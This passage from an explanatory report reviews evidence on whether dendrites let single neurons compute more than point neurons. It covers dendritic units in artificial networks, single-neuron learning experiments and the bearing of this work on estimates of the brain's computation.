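About 80 per cent of the spontaneous events produced little or no detectable signal at the soma. Cornejo and colleagues had expected 2.7 mV there, based on a formula in which voltage falls exponentially with distance. That formula may overestimate the voltage that reaches the soma, because brief signals in thin branches weaken more than steady ones. Inhibition and background activity could weaken the signals further.

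These results mean that a branch can have its own voltage, which it would need to compute separately. But a voltage that never reaches the soma does not affect the output. Cornejo and colleagues found that inputs had a clear effect when many were active together, but could not tell whether dendritic spikes contributed or the inputs simply added up.

### A test for independent branches

To show that branches compute independently, an experimenter would need to measure the total input $u_j$ to each of several branches, along with the cell's output spikes, while the animal behaves. An uncorrelated signal in one branch would not be enough. The output would have to depend on how the input was divided among the branches. In the two-layer model, this means that a sum of the separate branch responses $s(u_j)$ would have to predict new data better than a nonlinear function of a single weighted sum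 of the $u_j$. Suppressing the spikes in one branch, without changing its input, should also alter the output as the model predicts.

In *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026) simultaneously imaged glutamate arriving at tuft synapses and calcium in the same dendrites while mice performed a licking task. When a dendrite spiked, its synaptic input was higher for hundreds of milliseconds, and this increase was highly specific to that dendrite. This is good evidence that different dendrites can respond to different inputs, but it does not show how much each dendrite's response contributed to the cell's output. The blocking experiments do not show this either, because they acted on whole cells or whole tufts.

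Land, Galdamez and colleagues (2026), in *Designer indicators for two-photon recording of subthreshold voltage dynamics*, used improved indicators to track voltage changes of a few millivolts in the somas and fine dendrites of layer 5 cells in living mice. An earlier version of the paper describes simultaneous recordings from 16 somas and 44 of their dendrites at 20 to 70 frames per second. Each frame lasted 14 to 50 milliseconds, which is short enough to detect many NMDA spikes but too long to time a sodium spike. Antin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DENDRO*, say that fast, detailed voltage imaging of an entire dendritic tree is not yet possible, and propose reconstructing the voltage by combining two-dimensional video with the cell's three-dimensional shape.

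Recording time is another limit. Land and colleagues report that an earlier indicator allowed more than 30 minutes of continuous recording, and a cell that fires once per second produces 1,800 spikes in half an hour. Aizenbud and colleagues trained their network on about 100,000 spikes per simulated cell, with every input known. A first test in a living animal would therefore have to compare much simpler models, fitted to the total input of a few branches.

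## Artificial units modelled on dendrites

An experimenter knows every input and output of an artificial network, and can add or remove branches in its units and measure the effect. Dendritic networks often outperform ordinary ones in such tests. But dendritic units usually differ from ordinary units in several ways at once, and controlled comparisons in image recognition indicate that most of the gain comes from sparse wiring rather than the nonlinearity of the branches.

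### What a dendritic layer changes

A unit in a standard artificial network resembles a point neuron. A dendritic unit follows the two-layer model of the pyramidal cell and splits its inputs among branches, each with its own nonlinear function. Each branch usually receives only a few of the available inputs and connects to a single soma, so the wiring forms a tree.

A layer of $M$ units with $K$ branches each, where every branch reads $n$ inputs, has $MKn$ input weights and $MK$ weights from branch to soma. A fully connected layer of the same width with $N$ inputs has $MN$ weights. Take 256 units that read an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with eight branches per dendritic unit:

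| Design | Weights |
|---|---|
| 256 dendritic units, each branch reads 16 pixels | 34,816 |
| 256 ordinary units, each reads all 784 pixels | 200,704 |
| 256 dendritic units, each branch reads all 784 pixels | 1,607,680 |
| 2,048 ordinary units that feed 256 more, fully connected | 2,129,920 |

The dendritic layer has fewer weights only because its connections are sparse. If every branch received the whole image, the layer would be eight times as large as the ordinary one. The reduction also depends on the baseline. The sparse dendritic layer has about a sixth of the weights of the single ordinary layer, and a sixty-first of the weights of the two ordinary layers, which have the same number of nonlinear nodes as the dendritic layer.

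### Gains from sparse wiring

Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, used the two-layer baseline. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They trained both kinds of network on five sets of small images. In one dendritic version, each branch read 16 pixels from a small patch, and in another it read the whole image. These were the best accuracies across network sizes:

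| Images | Ordinary network | Branches read patches | Branches read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 89.3% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 91.6% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 83.4% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 49.1% | 57.0% | 60.1% |

Accuracy differed little except on CIFAR-10, but dendritic networks with restricted inputs matched the ordinary network's best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer weights. They also overfitted less. On EMNIST, the ordinary network and the patch version were almost equally accurate, but the ordinary network had a test loss of 2.1, compared with 0.6 for the patch version, because test loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Standard remedies such as dropout and early stopping reduced the ordinary network's overfitting on Fashion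 MNIST, though not to the level of the dendritic networks.

The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, passed 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than a decade ago. The dendritic network shares one of their advantages because it also takes input from small patches of the image.

Chavlis and Poirazi ran two controls. Fully connected networks given the same restricted inputs improved but remained less efficient than the dendritic ones. Networks with random sparse wiring and the same inputs came closer, which left a smaller advantage for the tree shape. Neither control removed the nonlinearity of the branches, so the experiments provide good evidence for sparse, tree-shaped wiring but little evidence about dendritic nonlinearity. Having fewer weights also didn't reduce the computation needed for training, because the software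 had to perform extra operations to reapply the wiring pattern after every training step.

Some ideas from dendrites can improve artificial networks without nonlinear branches. In *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks*, Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz (2021) divided each unit's weights by its number of contacts, a rule based on how dendrites respond to distributed synapses. Sparse networks learned better with this rule.

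### The branch nonlinearity on its own

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, separated the nonlinearity from the sparse wiring. Poirazi was one of the researchers. They let every branch read all the inputs and kept the number of weights equal. An ordinary layer with $D$ inputs and $D$ units has $D^2$ weights. A dendritic layer with $\hat D$ inputs, $\hat D$ units and $K$ branches per unit has $K\hat D^2$, so the two are equal if

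$$\hat D = \frac{D}{\sqrt K}$$

Giving each unit four branches therefore halves the number of units. Wu and colleagues made this change throughout ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. With equal numbers of weights, the dendritic and ordinary versions were about equally accurate, as long as the dendritic version kept at least a quarter as many units as the standard network. The same held after the researchers pruned 85 per cent of the weights. They conclude that the greater learning capacity reported in earlier studies, including Poirazi and Mel's from 2001, probably came mostly from sparse wiring and from the small size of the branches, which avoids redundancy.

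They did find that with 16 branches per unit, the network reached a similar accuracy while passing only a quarter as many values between layers. This is an advantage because moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. By one estimate they cite, fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

*Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (Safaai, Richards and colleagues, 2026) also compared branched units with a carefully matched baseline, units that had the same number of contacts directly on the soma. On CIFAR-10, branches helped when the network had few units, but the benefit shrank as the number of units grew. With 64 units and 1,200 contacts per unit, a single level of branches gave a small advantage if inhibition was subtracted from excitation, and no clear advantage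 if it acted by shunting. Arranging 120 branches in up to four successive levels did not make the network more accurate on clean images than putting them all in one level.

Units without branches did better when the images were very noisy, probably because each branch pooled only 50 contacts and independent noise in an average of $n$ inputs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. When Safaai and colleagues spread the same 6,000 contacts over two branches instead of 120, accuracy under noise rose by 13.9 percentage points in the shunting version. Chavlis and Poirazi had found dendritic networks more resistant to noise, but they added noise to the whole dataset, whereas Safaai and colleagues trained on clean images and tested on noisy ones. Chavlis and Poirazi also used a score that rewards small networks as well as resistance to noise.

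Networks with similar accuracy can differ in how much they rely on their branches. Safaai and colleagues took four-level trees with nearly equal accuracy and replaced the output of every outermost branch with its average value. Accuracy fell by 26.1 points in the shunting networks and by 1.2 points in the additive ones.

Image classification may also be a poor test of the benefits of nonlinear branches. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) uses a task that depends on which inputs vary together. Training with an NMDA-like nonlinearity produced more repeated contacts from the same inputs on branches near the soma, so the networks did adapt their wiring to the nonlinearity.

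### Context signals that select part of a network

Branches can also carry a separate signal about the current situation. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, gave each unit ordinary inputs $x$ and a set of branches that read a context signal $c$. The unit computes

$$y = (w \cdot x + b)\;\sigma\!\left(\max_j\, u_j \cdot c\right)$$

where $u_j$ holds the weights of branch $j$ and $\sigma$ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1. The branch that responds most strongly to the context thus sets a gate, which passes or suppresses the unit's ordinary response. The layer then keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Different contexts activate different, partly overlapping groups of units, so learning one task disturbs the others less.

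In one test, a simulated robot arm had to learn ten tasks at once. The dendritic network succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time and an ordinary network 76.6 per cent, although the ordinary network had slightly more weights and received the task's identity as an extra input. The gap was largest for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, where the dendritic network succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time and the ordinary network 17.3 per cent. An even larger ordinary network succeeded 73.1 per cent of the time overall, so size did not explain the difference.

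The branches themselves probably did not explain it either. The context signal was a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the current task and zeros elsewhere. The product $u_j \cdot c$ is therefore branch $j$'s weight for the current task, and taking the maximum over the branches leaves one number per task. After training, a table of ten gate settings could replace the ten branches and their ten weights each, although the branches may have helped training find good settings.

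In a second test, the network learned to classify handwritten digits under 100 different scramblings of the pixels, one after another. Ordinary networks largely forget the earlier tasks. The dendritic network's accuracy averaged 81.4 per cent over all 100 tasks when it was given the identity of each task during training, and 76.9 per cent when it had to infer it. Adding a method that slows changes to weights important for earlier tasks raised the average from 81.4 to 91.6 per cent.

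Iyer and colleagues tested gating and sparse activity separately, and each alone did significantly worse than the two combined. Adding branches raised accuracy only slightly, while letting more units stay active lowered it sharply.

### Branches with different timescales

*Temporal dendritic heterogeneity incorporated with spiking neural networks for learning multi-timescale dynamics* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each with several linear branches. The current on each branch decays at its own learned rate, like a memory unit in the ELM neuron. A branch that loses 1 per cent of its current at each step keeps 37 per cent after 100 steps, while one that loses half keeps 3 per cent after five. Each input goes to only one branch, so extra branches add almost no weights.

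The network reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on spoken digits converted into spikes, using about 50,000 parameters, compared with 90.4 per cent for the best earlier spiking network, which had 140,000. On spoken commands, it reached 82.5 per cent with 350,000 parameters, compared with an earlier best of 74.2 per cent with 770,000. The networks also had different numbers of layers, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the branches.

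Zheng and colleagues' own controls are more informative. Giving each unit a single branch raised accuracy by 4.7 points on the digits and 5.2 on the commands, compared with the same network without branches. A spike resets the voltage at the soma but not the branch current, so even one branch gives the unit a longer memory. More branches improved accuracy further, with diminishing returns.

Having several timescales helped in an artificial task that required the network to remember a slow signal and compute its XOR with each of a series of faster ones. One layer of single-branch units failed, but one layer of units with two branches each did much better. Two layers of single-branch units also solved the task, with about 99 per cent accuracy, as did one layer with recurrent connections. Branches with different timescales can therefore replace an extra layer or recurrent connections.

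*Dendritic Resonate-and-Fire Neuron for Effective and Efficient Long Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes an artificial neuron whose branches are each tuned to a different frequency. Going from one branch to 16 raised accuracy from 80.3 to 85.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 images presented as sequences. On a test of nested list operations, eight branches raised accuracy from 55.2 to 60.2 per cent, and using 16 added only another 0.1 points.

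### Many simple units or fewer complex ones

A network with a fixed number of parameters can have many simple units or fewer complex ones. Spieler and colleagues tested this trade-off in 2026 with networks of ELM neurons, whose internal complexity is easy to adjust. Each of $N$ units had $k_e$ internal parameters and $k_c$ connection weights, for a total of $P = N(k_e + k_c)$. At a fixed $P$, units of intermediate complexity worked best.

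Their explanation treats each unit as a noisy channel. The useful information in a layer is approximately

$$I = \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{P/(k_e+k_c)} \log_2\!\left(1 + s(k_e)\, i^{-\beta}\right)$$

where $s(k_e)$ is a unit's signal-to-noise ratio, which rises with its complexity up to a limit, and $\beta$ measures how much the units duplicate one another. Making the units more complex increases each term of the sum but reduces the number of terms. A larger budget favours both more units and more complex ones. When Spieler and colleagues quadrupled the budget on a language task, the best layer went from 512 units with 15 memory variables each to 1,024 units with 25.

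Nonlinearity inside the unit mattered in these networks. Without the hidden layer in each ELM neuron, performance improved more slowly as the units grew, even after accounting for the total number of parameters. This differs from Wu and colleagues' result, perhaps because an ELM neuron applies its nonlinearity to its memory as well as to its current inputs. The optimum may also depend on the training setup, which was the same for all the networks.

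### Dendritic hardware

Zheng and colleagues ran their networks on TianjicX, a chip that supports both spiking and conventional operations. The chip computed the somas in spiking mode and the branches in non-spiking mode. The digit network used four of the chip's 160 cores and the command network used 26. To fit the networks on the chip, they had to make each group of 32 neighbouring units share one assignment of inputs to branches, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

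Wu and colleagues estimated how far signals would travel on an idealised chip with a grid of processors. In sparse networks with equal numbers of weights, the distance signals travelled to reach the weights was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of branches per unit, so 16 branches would halve it. They did not measure energy use on a working chip.

### Use in leading AI systems

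Leading AI systems do not use dendritic units, as far as their published designs show. Spieler and colleagues say mainstream machine learning still builds models from extremely simple units. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the structural complexity of transformers is generally between units rather than inside them.

Dendritic units have been tested at far smaller scales than those of leading language models. Spieler and colleagues used theirs to predict 100 million bytes of Wikipedia one character at a time, whereas large language models train on trillions of words. Wu and colleagues also put dendritic units into the feedforward layers of a transformer and reported conclusions similar to those for ResNet-18. Safaai and colleagues replaced dense layers as wide as those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with smaller dendritic layers that performed comparably. However, learning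 which connections to keep can require many more candidate weights during training.

The units in large language models are not plain point neurons either. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) gives the typical form of a feedforward unit as a product of two weighted sums, one of which passes through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h = \sigma(w_G \cdot x + b_G)\,(w \cdot x + b)$$

If $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, one such unit can compute XOR. Let the first sum be $x_1 + x_2$ and the second $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$. The product is 0 with no active inputs, 0.5 with one and −1 with both, so a threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer. The product works as a gate, much as in Iyer and colleagues' network, but both sums use the same inputs, and the unit has no branches that process separate groups of inputs.

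## Whether dendrites add computing power or only overhead

Dendritic nonlinearities rarely make an artificial network more accurate when the number of weights is fixed. But biological neurons need dendrites anyway to collect their inputs, so anything the branches compute is an added benefit. Neuroscientists disagree about how large that benefit is.

On one view, each neuron is itself a network, so counting neurons greatly underestimates the brain's computing power. Beniaguev and colleagues conclude from their seven-layer fit that cortical networks are "deeper" than one would infer from the connections between cells. *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) argues that single-cell computation is critical to neural circuits and that standard models have ignored it since McCulloch and Pitts.

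On the other view, most of the complexity is overhead. A cell with thousands of inputs needs a lot of membrane, which forms long, leaky cables, and much of the machinery in those cables only helps to deliver a usable sum of the inputs to the soma. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone took a position between the two extremes in *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, notes from a study of the brain's computing power by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He expected better biophysics to explain how the brain assembles itself, but not to change estimates of its capacity by orders of magnitude.

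### From prediction to capability

The case for powerful neurons often starts from the size of the network needed to predict one, but a neuron can't necessarily do everything that network could do, such as learning to recognise images or sounds. Carlsmith (2020) makes this point in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* with the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't be used to do a supercomputer's other jobs.

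The size of the predicting network measures how hard it is to reproduce one fixed function. Useful computing power also depends on how many different functions a system can learn, and Beniaguev and colleagues describe a neuron as learning only at its input synapses, not in the hidden layers.

A rough count shows how much this matters. Suppose that every adjustable strength has 16 distinguishable levels, or 4 bits. The 10 million weights of the seven-layer network then hold 40 million bits. A neuron with 10,000 synapses holds 40,000 bits, so learning can choose among at most $2^{40{,}000}$ functions, however intricate the dendrites are. A point neuron with the same synapses has the same limit. If each synapse could also move to any of 100 branches, its location would add 6.6 bits, for a total of about 106,000. That is 2.7 times the point neuron's total but only 0.3 per cent of the network's.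 (Poirazi and Mel's larger gains in memory capacity were for synapses that all had the same strength.)

The inner layers may not be completely fixed. *Efficient dendritic learning as an alternative to synaptic plasticity hypothesis* (Hodassman, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the dendrites themselves adapt, and its model trees learned to recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly. But a few hundred adjustable branches would add little to the count above, even though each would affect many inputs.

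If a small network reproduces a neuron's output for every possible input, the neuron can't compute anything that the network can't. Spieler and colleagues' models, which have a few thousand parameters, therefore set an upper limit on what the simulated layer 5 cell could be computing. This limit holds only for the synaptic strengths and random inputs they used, and only to the accuracy they reached. To find out what a neuron can do with other synaptic strengths, researchers have to train it on a task.

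### Simplified neurons trained on tasks

In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed using a neuron's network copy to teach the neuron a task such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith agreed that success in biological neurons would be very strong evidence against simple models, but reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano was very sceptical that one cortical neuron could learn such a task. The main tests so far have used model neurons.

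In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, Jones and Kording (2020; final version 2021) trained a highly simplified dendritic tree. Each pixel of an image entered at one branch tip, and branches joined in pairs on the way to the soma. Each junction computed a weighted sum of its two inputs and shrank the result if it was negative. A larger version joined 32 such trees at one soma, and each tree received the whole image.

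Because a neuron either fires or stays silent, every task had two classes, and guessing would score about 50 per cent. From each of seven image collections, Jones and Kording chose the two classes that were hardest for a linear classifier to separate. They also trained ordinary networks with almost the same number of weights as the trees.

| Task | Linear classifier | One tree | Network with 2 hidden units | 32 trees | Network with 64 hidden units |
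|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 5 (MNIST) | 87.5% | 92.2% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 67.5% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| Letters (EMNIST) | 58.2% | 85.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 67.9% | 80.4% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| Cats and dogs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.9% | 58.1% | 61.2% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
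| Postal digits (USPS) | 83.6% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 90.7% |

One tree beat the linear classifier on six of the seven tasks. But the ordinary network of the same size, which had two hidden units and an output unit, beat the tree on five tasks and did about equally well on the other two. By this measure, the tree was no more powerful than three point neurons, although those three together had twice as many input connections.

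The 32 trees matched or nearly matched the network with 64 hidden units on most tasks, but they needed 32 contacts from every pixel, or 32,768 for an image of 1,024 pixels. By comparison, Jones and Kording cite an estimate of about four synapses between a pair of connected cells.

The linear classifier was probably a weak baseline, because the method used, linear discriminant analysis, can perform poorly when it has about as many inputs as examples. The researchers split the data into ten parts, which left roughly 1,000 training images of the two MNIST digits, with 1,024 pixels per image. The tree also had an advantage that a real neuron may lack, because 1,023 of its 2,047 weights were at the junctions and soma rather than at the synapses.

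Lauditi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving a linear neuron and a neuron with 27 nonlinear branches the same number of excitatory synapses, 999, and training both with the same method. The linear neuron reached its limit of one random pattern per synapse, while the nonlinear neuron learned up to 2.4 patterns per synapse and needed fewer training steps.

The nonlinear neuron also made fewer errors on new images when separating odd from even digits, two groups of clothing, or birds from ships. But when Lauditi and colleagues divided all ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups, its error rate was about 40 per cent, close to guessing. Nonlinear branches increased the number of patterns the neuron could store, but by less than threefold.

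### Detailed neurons trained on tasks

Detailed simulations can show whether such gains persist in a more realistic cell. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained Hay and colleagues' layer 5 model with its active dendrites. The cell received 1,000 excitatory synapses, and each random input pattern activated 200 of them at once. It had to fire for half the patterns and stay silent for the rest.

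They used the perceptron's learning rule, which strengthens all the active synapses when the cell fails to fire but should have, and weakens them when it fires but shouldn't have. With 1,000 patterns, a point neuron with only excitatory weights classified every pattern correctly, as did the detailed cell when its synapses were on the soma or basal dendrites. With 2,000 patterns, the point neuron scored 77 per cent and the detailed cell 75 or 76. Spreading the synapses over the whole tree lowered the detailed cell's score to 70.5 per cent.

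When all the synapses were on the apical tuft, accuracy fell to 62 per cent for 1,000 patterns and 55.8 per cent for 2,000. The training rule raised the conductance of these synapses far beyond the biological range, but accuracy stayed low. With many synapses active, the tuft's voltage was already close to the synapses' reversal potential, so strengthening a synapse could have little effect on the voltage at the soma. When Moldwin and Segev replaced the synapses with ones that delivered a fixed current, which doesn't saturate, accuracy recovered to 98.5 and 74.5 per cent.

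In this test, the dendritic tree reduced performance, and the active channels didn't fully compensate for it. But the learning rule was designed for a linear neuron, so it wasn't suited to exploiting interactions between synapses. And the tuft's disadvantage was small in another task, in which the cell had to distinguish noisy versions of two patterns. With 100 of the 1,000 inputs flipped, the cell scored 81.8 per cent with tuft synapses and 85 per cent with synapses on the soma.

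In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) derived a rule that takes dendrites into account. The rule changes each synapse according to when that synapse was active and the local dendritic voltage when the cell fires. They applied it to a detailed model of a mouse layer 2/3 cell with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses placed at random.

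In the simplest task, the cell had to fire for a green triangle or an orange square, but not for a green square or an orange triangle. No weighted sum can do this. A harder version had seven colours and seven shapes, with a random answer for each of the 49 combinations. Bicknell and Häusser compared the full model with a passive version, whose NMDA receptors did not depend on voltage, and a point neuron with all its synapses on the soma:

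| Task and form of input | Active | Passive | Point neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 features, firing rates | 81% | 78% | 53% |
| 7 × 7 features, firing rates | 73% | 72% | 62% |
| 7 × 7 features, well-timed bursts | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| 7 × 7 features, bursts within 75 ms | 80% | 77% | 67% |

The dendrites clearly helped when the input consisted of firing rates. With well-timed bursts, the point neuron did almost as well, because the learning rule could time each feature's peak effect so that only the wanted pairs added up to a spike. When the bursts had to fit into 75 milliseconds, there was less room to separate them, and the dendrites helped again.

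The voltage dependence of NMDA receptors added only three percentage points in the simplest task. In Beniaguev and colleagues' study, removing the NMDA current reduced the network needed to copy the cell from seven layers to one. The two studies simulated different cells and changed the receptors in different ways, but the contrast illustrates Carlsmith's point that a mechanism can make a neuron much harder to predict without making it much better at a task. The active model did tolerate noise better, and when Bicknell and Häusser fixed the wiring so that the usual solution was impossible, it found another, while the passive model failed.

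When the learning rule did not depend on local voltage, accuracy on the simplest task fell to 56 per cent in the active model and 55 per cent in the passive one. Dendrites are therefore useful for such tasks only if the synapses can learn to use them. The rule also needs an outside signal about whether the cell should have fired. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* (Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that uses only local calcium and a reward signal. With this rule, a model of a neuron from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, solved the same kind of problem.

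### A simulated neuron trained through its network copy

The TwinProp preprint (2026) reports much of the test that Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed, though in a simulated cell. Its method trains a detailed neuron model through a deep network that reproduces the model's behavior to the millisecond. The method uses the network to work out how each change to a synapse would affect the output, then adjusts both the strength of the synapses and their position on the dendrites.

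Trained this way, a model of a rat layer 5 cell classified natural images and sounds much more accurately than a perceptron or an integrate-and-fire neuron. The preprint reports that the model also solved XOR, arbitrary logical functions and 10-bit parity, in which the cell must fire when an odd number of its ten inputs are active. The model performed markedly worse when the dendritic nonlinearities were removed or the tree was collapsed.

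A point neuron, which applies a threshold to a single weighted sum, can classify at most 638 of the 1,024 input patterns in the parity task correctly, or 62 per cent. The simulated cell's result is therefore strong evidence that it can do what normally takes a network.

A network of 11 point neurons can solve 10-bit parity. The first detects whether at least one input is active, the second whether at least two are, and so on up to ten. The eleventh alternately adds and subtracts their outputs, which gives 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. Solving 10-bit parity therefore can't show that a neuron has more computing power than 11 point neurons. To support an estimate near 1,000, researchers would have to train the neuron on a task that smaller networks of point neurons can't learn.

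TwinProp also calculates how every synapse affects every error, information that a living neuron probably lacks. It shows that suitable synaptic strengths and positions exist, but not that a brain could find them.

### Bug or feature

In 2003, Michael Häusser and Bartlett Mel asked in the title of a review whether dendrites are a bug or a feature. They are a bug if a cell would work better with all its inputs at the soma and has to use some of its machinery to correct for the dendrites' effect on signals. The argument for this view is that active currents can make summation more linear. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith's argument that some active currents counteract the loss of signal along a dendrite, so the result at the soma is more like that of current injected there directly.

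The patch of membrane used earlier to explain NMDA spikes can illustrate this. It rests at −65 mV with leak conductance $G$, and each synapse now has an AMPA conductance of $0.061\,G$ and a maximum NMDA conductance of $0.28\,G$. With $k$ active synapses, the voltage settles where

$$G\,(V+65) = k\,\big(0.061\,G + 0.28\,G\,B(V)\big)\,(0-V)$$

and $B(V)$ is the same formula for the magnesium block as before.

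| Active synapses | AMPA and NMDA | AMPA only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 mV | 5.0 mV |
| 2 | 10.0 mV | 9.3 mV |
| 4 | 20.0 mV | 16.3 mV |
| 6 | 29.9 mV | 21.7 mV |

The AMPA-only synapses have a conductance of $0.083\,G$, which gives the same response to a single input as the mixed synapses. The AMPA-only synapses saturate, but the mixed synapses add almost perfectly because the growing NMDA conductance cancels the loss of driving force. In this range the patch simply adds its inputs, even though it contains a voltage-dependent receptor that might suggest a complicated nonlinear function. In simulations by Ujfalussy and colleagues, a single weighted sum likewise predicted most of the soma's voltage under lifelike input.

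The balance is delicate, however. If the NMDA conductance of each synapse is doubled, one synapse produces 6.4 mV and four produce 31 mV, which is more than four times as much. In Polsky, Mel and Schiller's slices, neighbouring inputs together produced more than two and a half times the sum of their separate effects. Correcting for saturation alone would give a ratio of one, so linearisation can't be the whole explanation, at least when inputs are clustered.

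Bicknell and Häusser's passive model learned to combine colours and shapes because its dendrites saturate, even though saturation looks like a defect if the cell's job is to add. Evidence that a mechanism compensates for distance therefore doesn't rule out the brain using it in other ways.

### The success of simple units in AI

Artificial neural networks provide another argument for the overhead view. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) suggests that knowing about neural networks and behaviour might be nearly enough to understand how brains compute. It notes that networks are now often the best models of cognition and their units sometimes respond much like real neurons in the visual and auditory systems. If systems built from simple units can write, reason and recognise images, those abilities don't seem to require dendrites.

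This is good evidence that dendrites are unnecessary for intelligence, but it doesn't show how many simple units it takes to match one neuron. If every cortical neuron did the work of ten units, a network of simple units could still match the cortex by having ten times as many. Both views therefore predict that large enough networks of simple units will succeed.

Dendrites could also reduce the resources a network needs. *Local processors* (2026), a review of active dendrites and AI, argues that dendrite-like designs may help with learning and energy efficiency, though it accepts that language models have exceeded all expectations. In the controlled comparisons in image recognition, branches cut the number of values passed between layers, which supports the point about energy.

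### Dendrites as carriers of teaching signals

Dendrites may also matter mainly for learning. In artificial networks, the standard training method is backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how each unit should have responded differently. In simplified form, each weight then changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\delta\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the input through that weight, $\delta$ is the correction for the unit and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A neuron that learned this way would have to receive $\delta$ without confusing it with its ordinary input. A point neuron has trouble doing so, because a sensory input of 8 plus a correction of 2 produces the same total as a sensory input of 10.

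A pyramidal cell could receive sensory signals on its basal dendrites and corrections on its apical tuft, which would keep the two apart. This is anatomically plausible because different kinds of projection target different parts of the dendritic tree, as *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* notes. The cell could then compare sensory signals with signals from higher brain areas.

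Several models use this arrangement. Konrad Körding and Peter König proposed learning with two sites of synaptic integration, and in 2017 Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards applied separated dendrites to deep learning. *Somatodendritic consistency check for temporal feature segmentation* describes a model by Sacramento and colleagues in which the error signal is the mismatch between a top-down prediction and the sensory input. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* (2023) highlights a model by Greedy and colleagues that can compute corrections across several layers in a single learning phase, without pausing to switch between sensory and teaching signals.

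A second compartment can help a neuron learn a task that a point neuron could also compute. In *Nonlinear Dendritic Coincidence Detection for Supervised Learning*, Schubert and Gros (2021) simulated a neuron with just two compartments. The apical compartment received the desired response. The basal compartment received sensory input and followed a standard Hebbian rule, which strengthens synapses that are active when the cell is. The basal input gradually came to match the apical target, even when much of the sensory input was irrelevant, and the cell learned a linear classification task.

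Dendrites could also make learning easier within a cell. Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in dendritic structures*, suggest that this is why evolution might prefer one complicated neuron to several simple ones that compute the same function. A spike travelling back into the dendrites immediately signals the cell's output to every branch, while the hidden units in a network of separate cells would need additional feedback connections to get that information. Their later paper, *Somato-dendritic Synaptic Plasticity and Error-backpropagation in Active Dendrites* (2016), derives a learning rule that works like backpropagation inside a single cell and depends on the timing of incoming, dendritic and output spikes.

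Marblestone also expects dendrites to support something like backpropagation, and thinks that point neurons can't fully explain why neural circuits look the way they do. But in the Open Philanthropy notes, Marblestone says that using the error signal to update a cell's synapses would not take much computation. If dendrites mainly carry teaching signals, a model of a trained brain might perform familiar tasks with much simpler neurons, and need the additional compartments only to learn new tasks.

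The experiments in living animals give this idea mixed support. Inhibiting tufts in the motor cortex impaired relearning but not established behaviour, as the idea predicts. But tufts in the visual cortex were almost never active without the soma. One might expect a separate teaching signal to appear alone sometimes, though calcium imaging could have missed a weak signal.

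## Converting neuron complexity into brain FLOP estimates

If dendrites let a neuron compute more than a point neuron can, an estimate of the brain's total computation should include the extra operations. Published adjustments range from doubling the operations per neuron to increasing them by several orders of magnitude. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about dendrites, but much of it comes from different ways of counting operations.

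### Early allowances for dendrites

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and about $10^{16}$ synaptic events per second in total. He allowed 1,000 calculations per event for nonlinear interactions in the dendrites and other parts of the neuron, which brought the total to $10^{19}$ calculations per second.

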